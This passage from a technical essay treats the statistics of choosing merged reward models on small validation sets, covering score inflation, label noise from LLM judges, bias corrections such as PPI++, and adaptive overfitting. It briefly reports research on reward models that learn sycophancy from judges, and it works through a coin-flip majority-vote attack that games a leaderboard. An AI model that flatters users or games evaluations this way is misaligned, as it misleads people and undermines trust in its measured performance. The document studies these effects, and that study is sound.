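How much of the winner's 4.0-point lead over the average is real depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the candidates' errors. The next table applies the formulas for correlated errors to the Tulu-2.5-RM scores. The fourth column uses the 2.1-point spread within methods, and the last column splits the winner's lead into a real part and a part due to error.

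| $\rho$ | Spread from luck (points) | Real share of variance, all 58 | Real share, within a method | Luck in the winner's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4% | 0% | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 33% | 0% | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 62% | 43% | 1.5 |

So between a third and nearly all of the winner's lead is probably luck, unless the errors overlap even more than those of the ImageNet classifiers, for which $\rho$ was about 0.6. The published tables give only totals, so we can't use them to narrow this range.

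The calculation also assumes that $\rho$ is the same for any two candidates. Merges made by the same method probably share more errors than merges made by different methods. If so, more of the variation within a method is real than the table shows, but chance can also raise or lower the scores of all of a method's merges together.

The winning configuration got 226 of the 400 pairs right, and the two runners-up each got 224. Seventeen other configurations came within ten pairs of the winner, which is one standard error. The winner used DARE with task vectors at weight 1.0, keeping a random 60% of each vector. The same merge with nothing dropped got 221 pairs right, so random dropping gained five pairs, and a different random seed could easily have erased that gain.

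### Duplicates and an impostor

The grid contains fewer than 58 different models. Averaging two models at weight 0.5 gives the same inner layers as adding half of each task vector to their common ancestor, so one merge appears under two names. The two versions differ slightly in how they treat the word embeddings. They got 196 and 197 of the 400 pairs right with Tulu-2.5-RM, and 203 and 204 with Tulu-3-RM.

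The TIES scores hardly depend on the weight. With Tulu-2.5-RM, the four densities (from 0.8 down to 0.2) scored 53.5, 53.8, 52.3 and 50.0% at weight 1.0, and the same at weight 0.5. At weight 0.7, the only change was one extra correct pair at the lowest density. The twelve settings therefore acted like about four, and the three-way tie for first place was between near-copies of the same model.

A likely reason is in the documentation of Arcee AI's *mergekit*, the tool that Li and colleagues used. By default, the tool rescales the weights in a weighted average so that they sum to 1, and the documentation lists the same parameters for TIES. If TIES also rescales its weights, a weight common to both models would cancel out. But the documentation also lists these parameters for task vectors, where the scores did change with the weight, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

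One detail in the scores supports it. In both searches, weights 1.0 and 0.5 gave identical TIES scores at every density, and only 0.7 differed. Computers multiply and divide by 1 and 0.5 exactly but have to round 0.7, so tiny rounding errors could explain the difference. With Tulu-3-RM, the scores at weight 0.7 differed from those at the other weights by up to four pairs at the same density. The winning TIES setting there had weight 0.7 and beat the same density at weight 1.0 by one pair, so if the explanation is right, it won because of rounding errors.

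The strangest score came from the task-vector merge with weight 0, which removes both task vectors and leaves the pre-trained language model. (The formula in the first version of the paper left out the pre-trained parameters, but Li and colleagues added them in the version published in July 2025.) The merged model also has the vision model's image-processing parts and a scoring layer that was trained on the output of different inner layers. There is little reason to expect this combination to work, but it scored 55.3%, which tied with weight 1.0 for the best task-vector result and beat 48 of the other 57 candidates.

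Weight 1.0 scored 55.3%. A model that guesses would do that well on 400 pairs about once in fifty tries, so one such score among 58 models is not very surprising. Luck is a simpler explanation than the pre-trained layers having picked up some surface feature that goes with the labels, because with Tulu-3-RM, the same layers with a different scoring layer got only 49.3%.

Weight 1.0 won the tie-break on 100 more pairs, which was presumably the right result, but 100 pairs are too few to decide reliably. If the two merges' errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a merge that is truly 5 points more accurate would come out ahead only about three times in four.

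### Did merging help?

Merging improved the score by far more than luck could explain. VL-RewardBench has 1,250 examples and was not used to choose the settings, so it works like an audit set, although its pairs differ in kind from the validation pairs. Tulu-2.5-RM alone, which processes only the text, scored 38.9% there, while the merge that had scored best on the 400 pairs reached 59.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

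The winner's 59.7% also beats the 56.2% scored by the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2-Vision. When Li and colleagues withheld the images, the same merge dropped to 44.5%, so most of the gain came from the images. Guessing gives 50% on this benchmark, and both parents scored below that. The merge is still about 10 points above guessing, or about seven standard errors.

The winner scored higher on the benchmark than on the validation set, but the two sets contain different pairs with different labels, so its validation score could still be inflated by a few points.

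The 400 pairs seem to have helped somewhat in ranking the methods. With Tulu-2.5-RM, ranking the five methods by best validation score gives the same order as VL-RewardBench, except that two adjacent methods are swapped. A random order would do at least that well one time in 24. With Tulu-3-RM, the match is much weaker. TIES came fourth on the validation set but first on the benchmark, with 66.0%, and the only clear agreement is that weighted averaging came last on both.

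Within a method, the evidence differs between weight and density. Both DARE methods did better at higher weights. They averaged 55.6% at weight 1.0 and 51.2% at weight 0.5 with Tulu-2.5-RM, and 56.0% and 51.8% with Tulu-3-RM. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the merges are near-copies of each other and the second search probably used the same pairs. It has some outside support, since Li and colleagues found that weight 1.0 was also best for DARE with task vectors and Tulu-2.5-RM on one part of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions about images. On VL-RewardBench, the weight made no significant difference.

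The choice of density looks more like noise. At weight 1.0, the best density for DARE with task vectors was 0.6 with one reward model and 0.2 with the other. Li and colleagues note that merges stay strong even at low densities, so a team that picks the wrong density probably loses little. The team may have used the validation set to find a good method, and perhaps a good weight, but learned almost nothing about density. The top score would then be a poor estimate of the selected merge's accuracy, even though the choice was fine.

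Li and colleagues call for better validation sets. They found that the best settings differed between benchmarks, and they list the lack of experiments on the validation set among the study's limitations. The TIES merge with Tulu-3-RM, for example, had the highest VL-RewardBench score of all the merges they tested but did worse than chance on TextVQA, which asks about text in images. Choosing from eight answers, it picked a correct one 28.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% for random picking. More RLAIF-V pairs would have reduced the noise in the scores, but might not have revealed a failure on another task.

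### DogeRM and its 32 pairs

*DogeRM*, an earlier project by the same four researchers, used a far smaller validation set. Lin and colleagues describe validating the merge weight on the mathematics and code pairs of Auto-J Eval, a benchmark with GPT-4 labels. They don't state how many mathematics pairs there are, but the published scores imply 32. Three of those scores are 84.4, 87.5 and 90.6%, which correspond to 27, 28 and 29 correct out of 32, and no smaller set can produce all three.

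Two other published scores, 84.2% and 90.2%, don't fit 32 pairs. The first is probably a typo, since another table in the paper lists the same reward model at 84.4%. The second, a reward model's accuracy on the pairs it had just trained on, has no obvious explanation. A set of 64 would also fit the first three scores, but only if every count of correct pairs happened to be even. So 32 is very likely but not certain. The same method gives 84 pairs for the code set, which fits all six different code scores in the paper's tables.

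With 32 pairs, each pair is worth 3.1 points. The original reward model scored 84.4%, and its merges with two mathematics models, a code model, and a mathematics and a code model together all scored 87.5%. Each of these improvements amounts to one pair, as does the improvement from 87.5% to 90.6% for a reward model built on Mistral, another language model. The standard error at 87.5% accuracy is nearly 6 points. The set is too small to rank 21 merge weights, and many of them are bound to tie.

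The result didn't depend on finding the exact best weight. Lin and colleagues recommend weights from 0.2 to 0.5, based on how RewardBench accuracy changed with the weight, and they used 0.35 for all the main merges with a single specialist model. Using one value from the middle of that range leaves much less room for luck than picking the best-scoring weight for each merge. The RewardBench gains are still not fully independent evidence, because the recommended range came from the same benchmark.

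GSM8K provides better evidence because its school mathematics problems have known answers, so no judge is needed. A chatbot wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one. The original reward model picked a correct solution 35.3% of the time, and its merges with the two mathematics models picked one 40.7% and 40.5% of the time. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a gain of 5 points is unlikely to be luck. The Mistral merge raised the rate from 44.2% to 46.6%, but that gain is less certain. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, merging with the code model changed nothing, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's solutions left little room for improvement.

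Training the original reward model on the Auto-J mathematics pairs, instead of using them to choose a weight, raised its accuracy on those pairs to 90.2%, the best mathematics score of any version of that reward model. On GSM8K, it picked a correct solution 35.2% of the time, no better than before the training.

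## What machine-made labels add to the error

When a judge supplied the labels, the winner's score contains label error as well as inflation. Label error is the difference $b_k - a_k$ between a candidate's agreement with the judge and its true accuracy. If the judge's mistakes are random, they make the ranking less reliable, but more pairs will compensate. If a candidate makes the same mistakes as the judge, those mistakes are scored as correct, and more pairs labeled by that judge won't help.

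### Random mistakes

Suppose the judge mislabels a share $f$ of the pairs, and which pairs these are has nothing to do with the candidates. A candidate with true accuracy $a$ matches the judge's label when both are right, on a share $a(1-f)$ of the pairs, and when both are wrong, on a share $(1-a)f$. Its measured accuracy is therefore

$$b = a(1-f) + (1-a)f = f + (1-2f)\,a.$$

With a label error rate of $f = 0.15$, candidates with true accuracies of 70% and 74% have measured accuracies of 64.0% and 66.8%. Every score moves toward 50%, and the gap between two candidates is multiplied by $1-2f$, which here reduces it from 4 points to 2.8. An error rate of 15% is realistic, perhaps optimistic. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) ran six language models as judges on the *RewardBench 2* pairs and reports accuracies from 69% to 87%.

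A smaller gap takes more pairs to detect. A wrong label doesn't change how many pairs are discordant, because the candidates still disagree and the label only decides which of them gets the point. The noise in the comparison therefore stays almost the same while the gap shrinks, and the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2f)^2}.$$

This factor is 2.0 when 15% of the labels are wrong ($f = 0.15$), 4 at 25% and 11 at 35%. If the candidates' errors overlap as much as those of the ImageNet classifiers ($\rho = 0.6$), it takes about 400 correctly labeled pairs for the gap between 70% and 74% to equal two standard errors, or about 820 pairs if 15% of the labels are wrong. The extra pairs may still be worth adding, since machine labels are cheap, but the team has to run every candidate on them.

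Random label error can also hide inflation. In the earlier example, there were 100 candidates and 400 pairs, with true accuracies averaging 75%, a spread of 1 point and independent errors. If 15% of the labels are wrong, the winner scores about 73.6% on average, which looks cautious because its true accuracy is about 75.7%. But the wrong labels have made the choice worse, reducing the winner's true lead over the average candidate from 1.05 points to 0.7.

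### Mistakes that a candidate shares with the judge

Now let $w_k$ be the share of pairs on which candidate $k$ and the judge are both wrong. The candidate is wrong on $1-a_k$ of the pairs and the judge on $f$, so at least one of them is wrong on $1-a_k+f-w_k$. They agree on all the remaining pairs, where both are right, and also on the $w_k$ where both are wrong:

$$b_k = a_k - f + 2w_k$$

The judge's error rate $f$ is the same for every candidate, so ranking candidates by agreement with the judge is the same as ranking them by $a_k + 2w_k$. A candidate can therefore offset a loss of 2 percentage points in accuracy by sharing the judge's mistakes on 1 percentage point more of the examples.

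Suppose the judge mislabels 150 of every 1,000 pairs. Candidate A learned from other data, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Candidate B learned from the judge's labels and repeats 100 of the judge's 150 mistakes.

| Per 1,000 pairs | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, by correct labels | 740 | 700 |
| Wrong together with the judge | 39 | 100 |
| Agrees with the judge | 668 | 750 |

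Candidate B is 4 points less accurate than A but scores 8.2 points higher. If their mistakes are unrelated, B outscores A about 90% of the time on 100 machine-labeled pairs and more than 99% of the time on 400, so using more pairs makes the wrong choice more likely. B could share fewer of the judge's mistakes and still outscore A. It would share 45 by chance alone, and 60 are enough to put it ahead.

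A reward model trained on a judge's labels can learn any of the judge's mistakes that follow a pattern. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this effect theoretically for human annotators who favor responses that agree with the user. A reward model fitted to their comparisons can learn that agreement is good in general, even from data that cover both sides of an issue. Human labels can therefore be wrong too, and the same argument applies to machine annotators.

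In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), language models judged the same text after a user had said they liked or disliked it. A reward model fitted to the preferences of Google's Gemma gave a positive weight to sycophancy, although the written principles guiding Gemma's judgments explicitly discourage it. The effect appeared in all three models tested and carried over to types of text absent from training.

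Trained models also pick up biases that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of responses, such as length and list formatting, had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices. If the judge has the same biases, its labels will favor those features.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that each judge favored its own "student", a language model trained on text that the judge had generated. The bias was stronger for smaller students and especially hard to detect on subjective questions. This is only indirect evidence about reward models, because the students wrote responses and did not score them. Still, it suggests caution about merge searches, where a judge's labels could push the chosen weight toward whichever parent was trained on that judge's output.

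### Why the judge's labels can't expose its bias

A team with only the judge's labels can measure $b_k$ but can't tell how much of it comes from accuracy and how much from mistakes the reward model shares with the judge. A reward model could score 75% because it is accurate or because it reproduces the judge's labels, including the wrong ones.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result about the judge itself. A common way to remove a judge's bias toward, say, long answers is to add the bias to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate it along with quality:

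$$P(\text{judge picks } A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + \kappa\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one, $c$ is the verbosity bias, and $\kappa$ is the judge's bias toward the answer shown first. Adding any number $\delta$ to the quality of every wordy answer and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A team therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether the judge overrates wordy answers or wordy answers are better. Of the two biases, the team can measure only $\kappa$, by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders.

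More data doesn't help determine $c$. Xu and colleagues tested 48 sets of real judgments and found that, within each set, every value of $c$ fitted equally well, even after they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. Software will still print an estimate, but it comes from the method's assumption that quality and length are unrelated. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries did tend to be better. After correcting for length, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

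One solution is to write a terse and a wordy version of the same content. The two versions are then equal in quality by construction, so any preference between them is due to the bias. Xu and colleagues could measure $c$ with this design in every set where they tried it. The design can't detect biases toward features that nobody thought to vary.

Another solution is to check the correction against a few trusted labels and use it only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per setting. These trials reused only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 6% of sets. With 40 trusted comparisons, the test approved a useful correction only 59% of the time.

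The size of verbosity bias depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues had fifteen language models compare answers to find the five best of 30. The answers were made of true and false statements, some padded with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. GPT-4o-mini found 56% of the top five without a correction and 76% with one, and Llama-3.1-8B improved from 50% to 82%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five without a correction, and Xu and colleagues conclude that frontier judges have no verbosity bias.

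That conclusion is based on only one to three sets of answers for each frontier judge, with a single prompt. At least one of these judges still had some estimated bias (+0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with +1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B), but too little to change the top five. Telling true statements from false ones is presumably easy for a strong model, so the result may not apply to matters of taste. Still, replacing a cheap judge with a strong one looks like a sensible first step, though it costs 10 to 100 times as much per comparison.

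### Adding more judges

If one judge makes systematic mistakes, a vote among several might cancel them. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on three language-understanding datasets with 100 human labels per item. He measured the panel's size in independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

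$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset $\bar\phi$ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

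The panel beat its best member on only one of the three datasets, by 0.2 points, and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped, since the methods Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers.

Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges gave the same answer on the main dataset, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Malik and colleagues dropped the items on which two judges disagreed. This removes many of the mistakes that only one judge makes but leaves the mistakes they share, which a candidate trained on similar data is most likely to repeat.

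Li argues for large panels anyway, if the team has some correctly labeled pairs. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the team can reverse its votes. More generally, if the team knows exactly how the judges' votes relate to the correct answer, adding a judge can't make the team's probability estimates worse. Li weighted each judge by its accuracy, then calibrated the result by rescaling the panel's probabilities to fit the labeled pairs. On *RewardBench 2*, with 174 reward models as judges, the calibrated full panel had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. (Log loss penalizes confident wrong predictions, and lower is better.) The full panel also beat the top three and top five on three other benchmarks.

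There is good reason to doubt these numbers. Rescaling a panel's probabilities shouldn't make its choices much more accurate, but on the benchmark JudgeBench it raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. The data probably coded the correct response the same way in every pair, so the rescaled vote could be perfect by always giving the same answer. If so, the experiment doesn't show that large panels are better. Before rescaling, smaller panels were more accurate, with the top three judges getting 80.3% right on JudgeBench and the full panel 73.9%. The theoretical argument still holds, but the team would need enough correct labels to learn how much to trust each judge.

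### Correcting the scores with human labels

A small set of human-labeled pairs can correct scores from a large machine-labeled set. One method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from epidemiology, where researchers used it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires two error rates for the judge:

- $q_1$, the judge's accuracy on the pairs that the candidate gets right;
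- $q_0$, the judge's accuracy on the pairs that the candidate gets wrong.

The expected score is then $b = q_1 a + (1-q_0)(1-a)$. With purely random mistakes, both rates equal $1-f$ and this becomes the formula for random label error. Solving for $a$ and putting in the measured score $s_k$ gives the estimate:

$$\hat a_k = \frac{s_k + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example above, the judge is right on 650 of the 700 pairs that candidate B gets right ($q_1 = 0.929$) and on 200 of the 300 that it gets wrong ($q_0 = 0.667$). The corrected score is $(0.75 + 0.667 - 1)/0.595 = 0.70$, which is B's true accuracy. The correction is unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is then close to zero and small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the result.

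Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates. The team scores the candidate on $n$ machine-labeled pairs, then on $m$ further pairs with both kinds of label. If $\bar M_k$ is the candidate's score on these $m$ pairs by the judge's labels and $\bar H_k$ is its score by the human labels, the difference between the two estimates the label error, and the team subtracts it:

$$\hat a_k = s_k - (\bar M_k - \bar H_k)$$

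A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the machine labels only as far as they help:

$$\hat a_k = \bar H_k + \lambda\,(s_k - \bar M_k), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

$H$ and $M$ are the candidate's results (1 or 0) on a single pair according to the human and machine labels, respectively. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the judge's labels. If the judge is useless, the best value $\lambda^*$ is zero, so the method uses only the human labels.

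Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons (41 to 49 labels) and the judges GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 for the rest. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the confidence interval contains the true win rate, and it should be about 90% for a 90% interval.

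| Method | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels taken as correct | from 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | somewhat above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | about 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

So an uncorrected judge can be wrong every time, and where it did well, its errors happened to cancel out. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true value because they covered most of the range from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method can beat PPI++ on right-or-wrong data like these.

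PPI++ performed best in the comparison, but the judges seem to have contributed nothing. An ordinary 90% interval based on 41–49 human labels alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges predicted these votes poorly, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46.

Better judges help, but only up to a point. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a large-sample formula that also applies to PPI++ with the best $\lambda$:

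$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a_k) \approx \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{m}\left(1 - \frac{n}{n+m}\,r^2\right)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between $H$ and $M$. For candidate A and its 85%-accurate judge, $r^2$ is 0.43. With 200 human-labeled and 2,000 machine-labeled pairs, the corrected score is as precise as one from 326 human-labeled pairs. Unlimited machine labels would raise that equivalent only to 348.

When human labels are very scarce, Shen and colleagues suggest limiting the judge's error rates to a plausible range calculated from those labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the data by the judge's confidence. Fixing the error rates at assumed values is riskier, because a wrong assumption leaves a bias that more data won't remove.

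### Comparing two corrected candidates

If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the same for both candidates, the judge shrinks the gap between them by the factor $J$ but keeps their order. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides the gap by $J$, which restores its size. A correction that uses one set of error rates for both candidates therefore cannot change which of them is ahead.

In the example, the judge's rates for candidate A are $q_0 = q_1 = 0.85$. If the team uses them for B as well, B's corrected score is $(0.75 + 0.85 - 1)/0.7 = 0.857$, almost 16 points too high. B's false lead grows from 8.2 points to 11.7. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula for this bias when A's rates serve for B:

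$$\text{bias} = \frac{a_B\,(J_B - J_A) - (q_{0,B} - q_{0,A})}{J_A}$$

Fiedler found the same failure in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge model decided whether their reasoning led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's judgments put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

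Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate human labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. In mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the measured difference in $J$ between the models could have been due to chance. A team therefore can't assume that the rates are equal just because a small sample shows no clear difference.

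Comparing reward models takes fewer human labels than comparing chatbots, because the candidates all score the same pairs and one human label per pair shows whether each candidate was right. Each chatbot writes its own answers, which need new labels. With reward models, the team can therefore measure the judge's error rates, or apply PPI++, separately for every candidate without collecting more labels. If only two candidates remain, people need to label only the pairs on which the two disagree.

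Correcting each candidate's score removes the bias toward candidates that share the judge's mistakes, but the scores are still noisy. With 200 human-labeled and 2,000 machine-labeled pairs, candidate A's corrected score has a standard error of 2.4 points. If a team corrects the scores of 100 equally good candidates this way and the errors in those scores are independent, the highest corrected score will be about 6 points too high on average. Because the team used the 200 human-labeled pairs to choose the winner, it can't also use them as an audit set.

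## What changes when the same validation set guides the search

The calculations so far assume that a team settles its list of candidates before looking at any scores, but few teams do this. Teams usually train some reward models, merge the ones that scored best, adjust the merge weights that look promising, and score everything on the same few hundred pairs. Later candidates then depend on earlier scores, which is called adaptive reuse. As a result, a later candidate's score can be too high even if the team never picks that candidate from a list.

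Suppose a team scores 18 reward models on 400 pairs. Each model has a true accuracy of 75%, and their errors are independent. The top two will score about 3.4 points too high on average. The team then merges these two with equal weights and scores the merge on the same pairs. If the merge's score is the average of its parents' scores, it is also about 3.4 points too high, even though the team tried only one merge. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6 instead, the merge's score is about 2.2 points too high.

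### Bounds for fixed and adaptive lists

Earlier sections calculated average inflation. A worst-case bound instead limits how far off any score on the list is likely to be. For one candidate that the team chose without reference to the $n$ validation pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\big(|s_k - b_k| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $k$ such candidates, the chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is called the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a tolerated failure rate $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

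$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 400 pairs and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is 6.8 points for one candidate, 10.2 for 100 and 12.7 for 10,000. It grows like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ candidates and $n$ pairs, so adding candidates raises it slowly.

Hoeffding's inequality fails for a candidate that depends on the validation pairs. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, describe adaptive reuse as a rule $\mathcal{A}$ that turns all earlier candidates and scores into the next candidate:

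$$f_t = \mathcal{A}(f_1, s_1, \dots, f_{t-1}, s_{t-1}).$$

The scores come from the validation pairs, so $f_t$ depends on those pairs too. The rule may build a candidate that scores higher on these pairs than it would on new ones, and the inequality does not bound this effect.

The union bound still works if it covers every candidate that the team could have built. As Mania and colleagues point out, a score on $n$ pairs can take only $n+1$ values. If the team follows a fixed rule, its second candidate is one of $n+1$ possibilities, depending on the first score. The third is one of $(n+1)^2$, and the last is one of $(n+1)^{k-1}$. All these possibilities follow from the rule alone, before anyone draws the validation set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them. The sum now has about $(n+1)^{k-1}$ terms instead of $k$, and the logarithm turns the exponent into a factor:

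$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{(k-1)\ln(n+1) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Apart from the logarithm, this bound grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 400 pairs, it reaches 50 points at 34 candidates, which makes it useless as a guarantee. The error in one simple construction does grow at this rate, although bounds can be far too pessimistic in general.

### 65.5% accuracy from coin flips

People who enter machine-learning competitions usually see their scores on the test set but not its labels. Blum and Hardt designed an attack that creates as much bias as possible with a given number of submissions, using a majority vote. A version for preference pairs works like this:

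1. Generate $k$ candidates that decide every pair by a coin flip.
2. Score each of them on the same $n$ validation pairs.
3. Flip every candidate that scored below 50%, so that it prefers the other response in each pair. (For a reward model, this means multiplying its output by $-1$.)
4. Let all $k$ candidates vote on each pair, and take the majority's choice.

A coin-flip candidate's score is close to $\tfrac12 + Z/(2\sqrt{n})$, where $Z$ is a standard normal draw. Flipping the low scorers turns $Z$ into $|Z|$, which averages $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The average score after flipping is therefore

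$$p = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}},$$

or 52.0% with 400 pairs. The construction treats all pairs alike, so $p$ is also the chance that a given candidate is right on a given validation pair.

The candidates flip separate coins, so their votes are independent. The number of correct votes on a pair then has mean $kp$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}/2$. The majority is right if this number exceeds $k/2$ (a coin flip can settle ties), which has probability

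$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k\,(p - \frac12)}{\sqrt{k}/2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right).$$

For $k = 100$ and $n = 400$, this is $\Phi(0.399)$, or 65.5%. The votes are still coin flips on a new pair, so the true accuracy is 50% and the remaining 15.5 points are inflation. When $k$ is well below $n$, the inflation is approximately $\sqrt{k/n}\,/\,\pi$.

Validation accuracy on 400 pairs, when true accuracy is 50%:

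| Coin-flip candidates | Highest single score | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.8% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 65.5% |
| 1,000 | 58.1% | 89.6% |

Choosing the top scorer inflates the validation score through one candidate's luck, while the vote adds up the luck of all the candidates. Adding pairs reduces this inflation slowly. With 100 candidates, reducing it to 1 point takes about 16,000 pairs for the top scorer and about 100,000 for the vote.

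The attack needs only one bit from each score, whether it was above or below 50%, so rounding the scores to whole percentages would hardly weaken it. Together, 100 such bits can select any one of $2^{100}$ possible votes. A union bound over all of these votes allows an error of 30 points, about twice the error the vote produces. Only the vote depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause this error.

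### How far greedy averaging resembles the vote

A common way to merge many reward models is greedy averaging. The team starts with the highest-scoring model, tries adding the others in descending order of score, and keeps each one only if the average's validation score doesn't fall. Mania and colleagues note that the adaptive strategy behind the $\sqrt{k/n}$ bias resembles this kind of selective combination.

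In both cases, the validation scores decide which candidates to include, so the combination accumulates many small leads that may be luck. Greedy averaging drops low scorers instead of flipping them, but dropping also raises the validation score when the candidates are only coin flips. Out of 100 such candidates, the roughly 50 that remain would together reach 61.1% on the validation set. Greedy averaging also scores every trial average on the same pairs, which creates more chances to select a lucky result.

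Unlike coin flippers, who are all equally bad, reward models differ in quality, so averaging the high scorers can produce a real improvement.

Reward models also make many of the same mistakes. By the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges, 100 reward models with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 1.7 independent votes. If the models agree on most pairs, including or excluding one of them changes few verdicts, so choosing among them does little to fit the validation set. Finally, averaging parameters only approximates a vote. The majority-vote result is best read as the damage a hostile team could do, and an honest team that averages its best models should expect much less.

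### Where validation scores enter a merge search

Automated merge searches use the validation set more systematically. Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, merged 16 checkpoints of a language model with 104 billion parameters, most of which a developer would normally discard. They searched for the 16 weights with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy):

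1. Propose: draw a group of weight vectors from a normal distribution.
2. Merge: build the model for each vector.
3. Score: test each merge on the validation tasks. Validation information enters here.
4. Update: move the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best-scoring vectors, and stretch it in the directions that led to high scores. The validation scores now shape the next proposals.
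5. Repeat, then return the merge with the highest score. The same scores now select the winner.

Step 4 is closely related to greedy averaging. For plain weighted sums, averaging several weight vectors gives the same model as averaging the merges built from them, so the new centre is an average of the best-scoring merges. The algorithm repeats this selection and averaging in every generation.

Khalifa and colleagues ran 50 merges per search. The default group size for 16 weights is about 12, so the algorithm could update its distribution only about four times. They also gave it the scores of the 16 checkpoints and two simple merges at the start, so validation scores could influence even the early proposals.

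Bayesian optimization replaces the evolving distribution with a statistical model of the scores. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization*, used it to merge six small language models, each trained for a different task. Their method, DF-Merge, works as follows:

1. Merge and score 10 random weight vectors.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. This model predicts the score of any untried weights $\lambda$, with a margin of uncertainty, from the scores of similar weights.
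3. Propose the weights with the largest expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(f(\lambda) - f^*, 0)]$, where $f(\lambda)$ is the uncertain score and $f^*$ is the best score so far.
4. Merge, score, and return to step 2, for 50 rounds.

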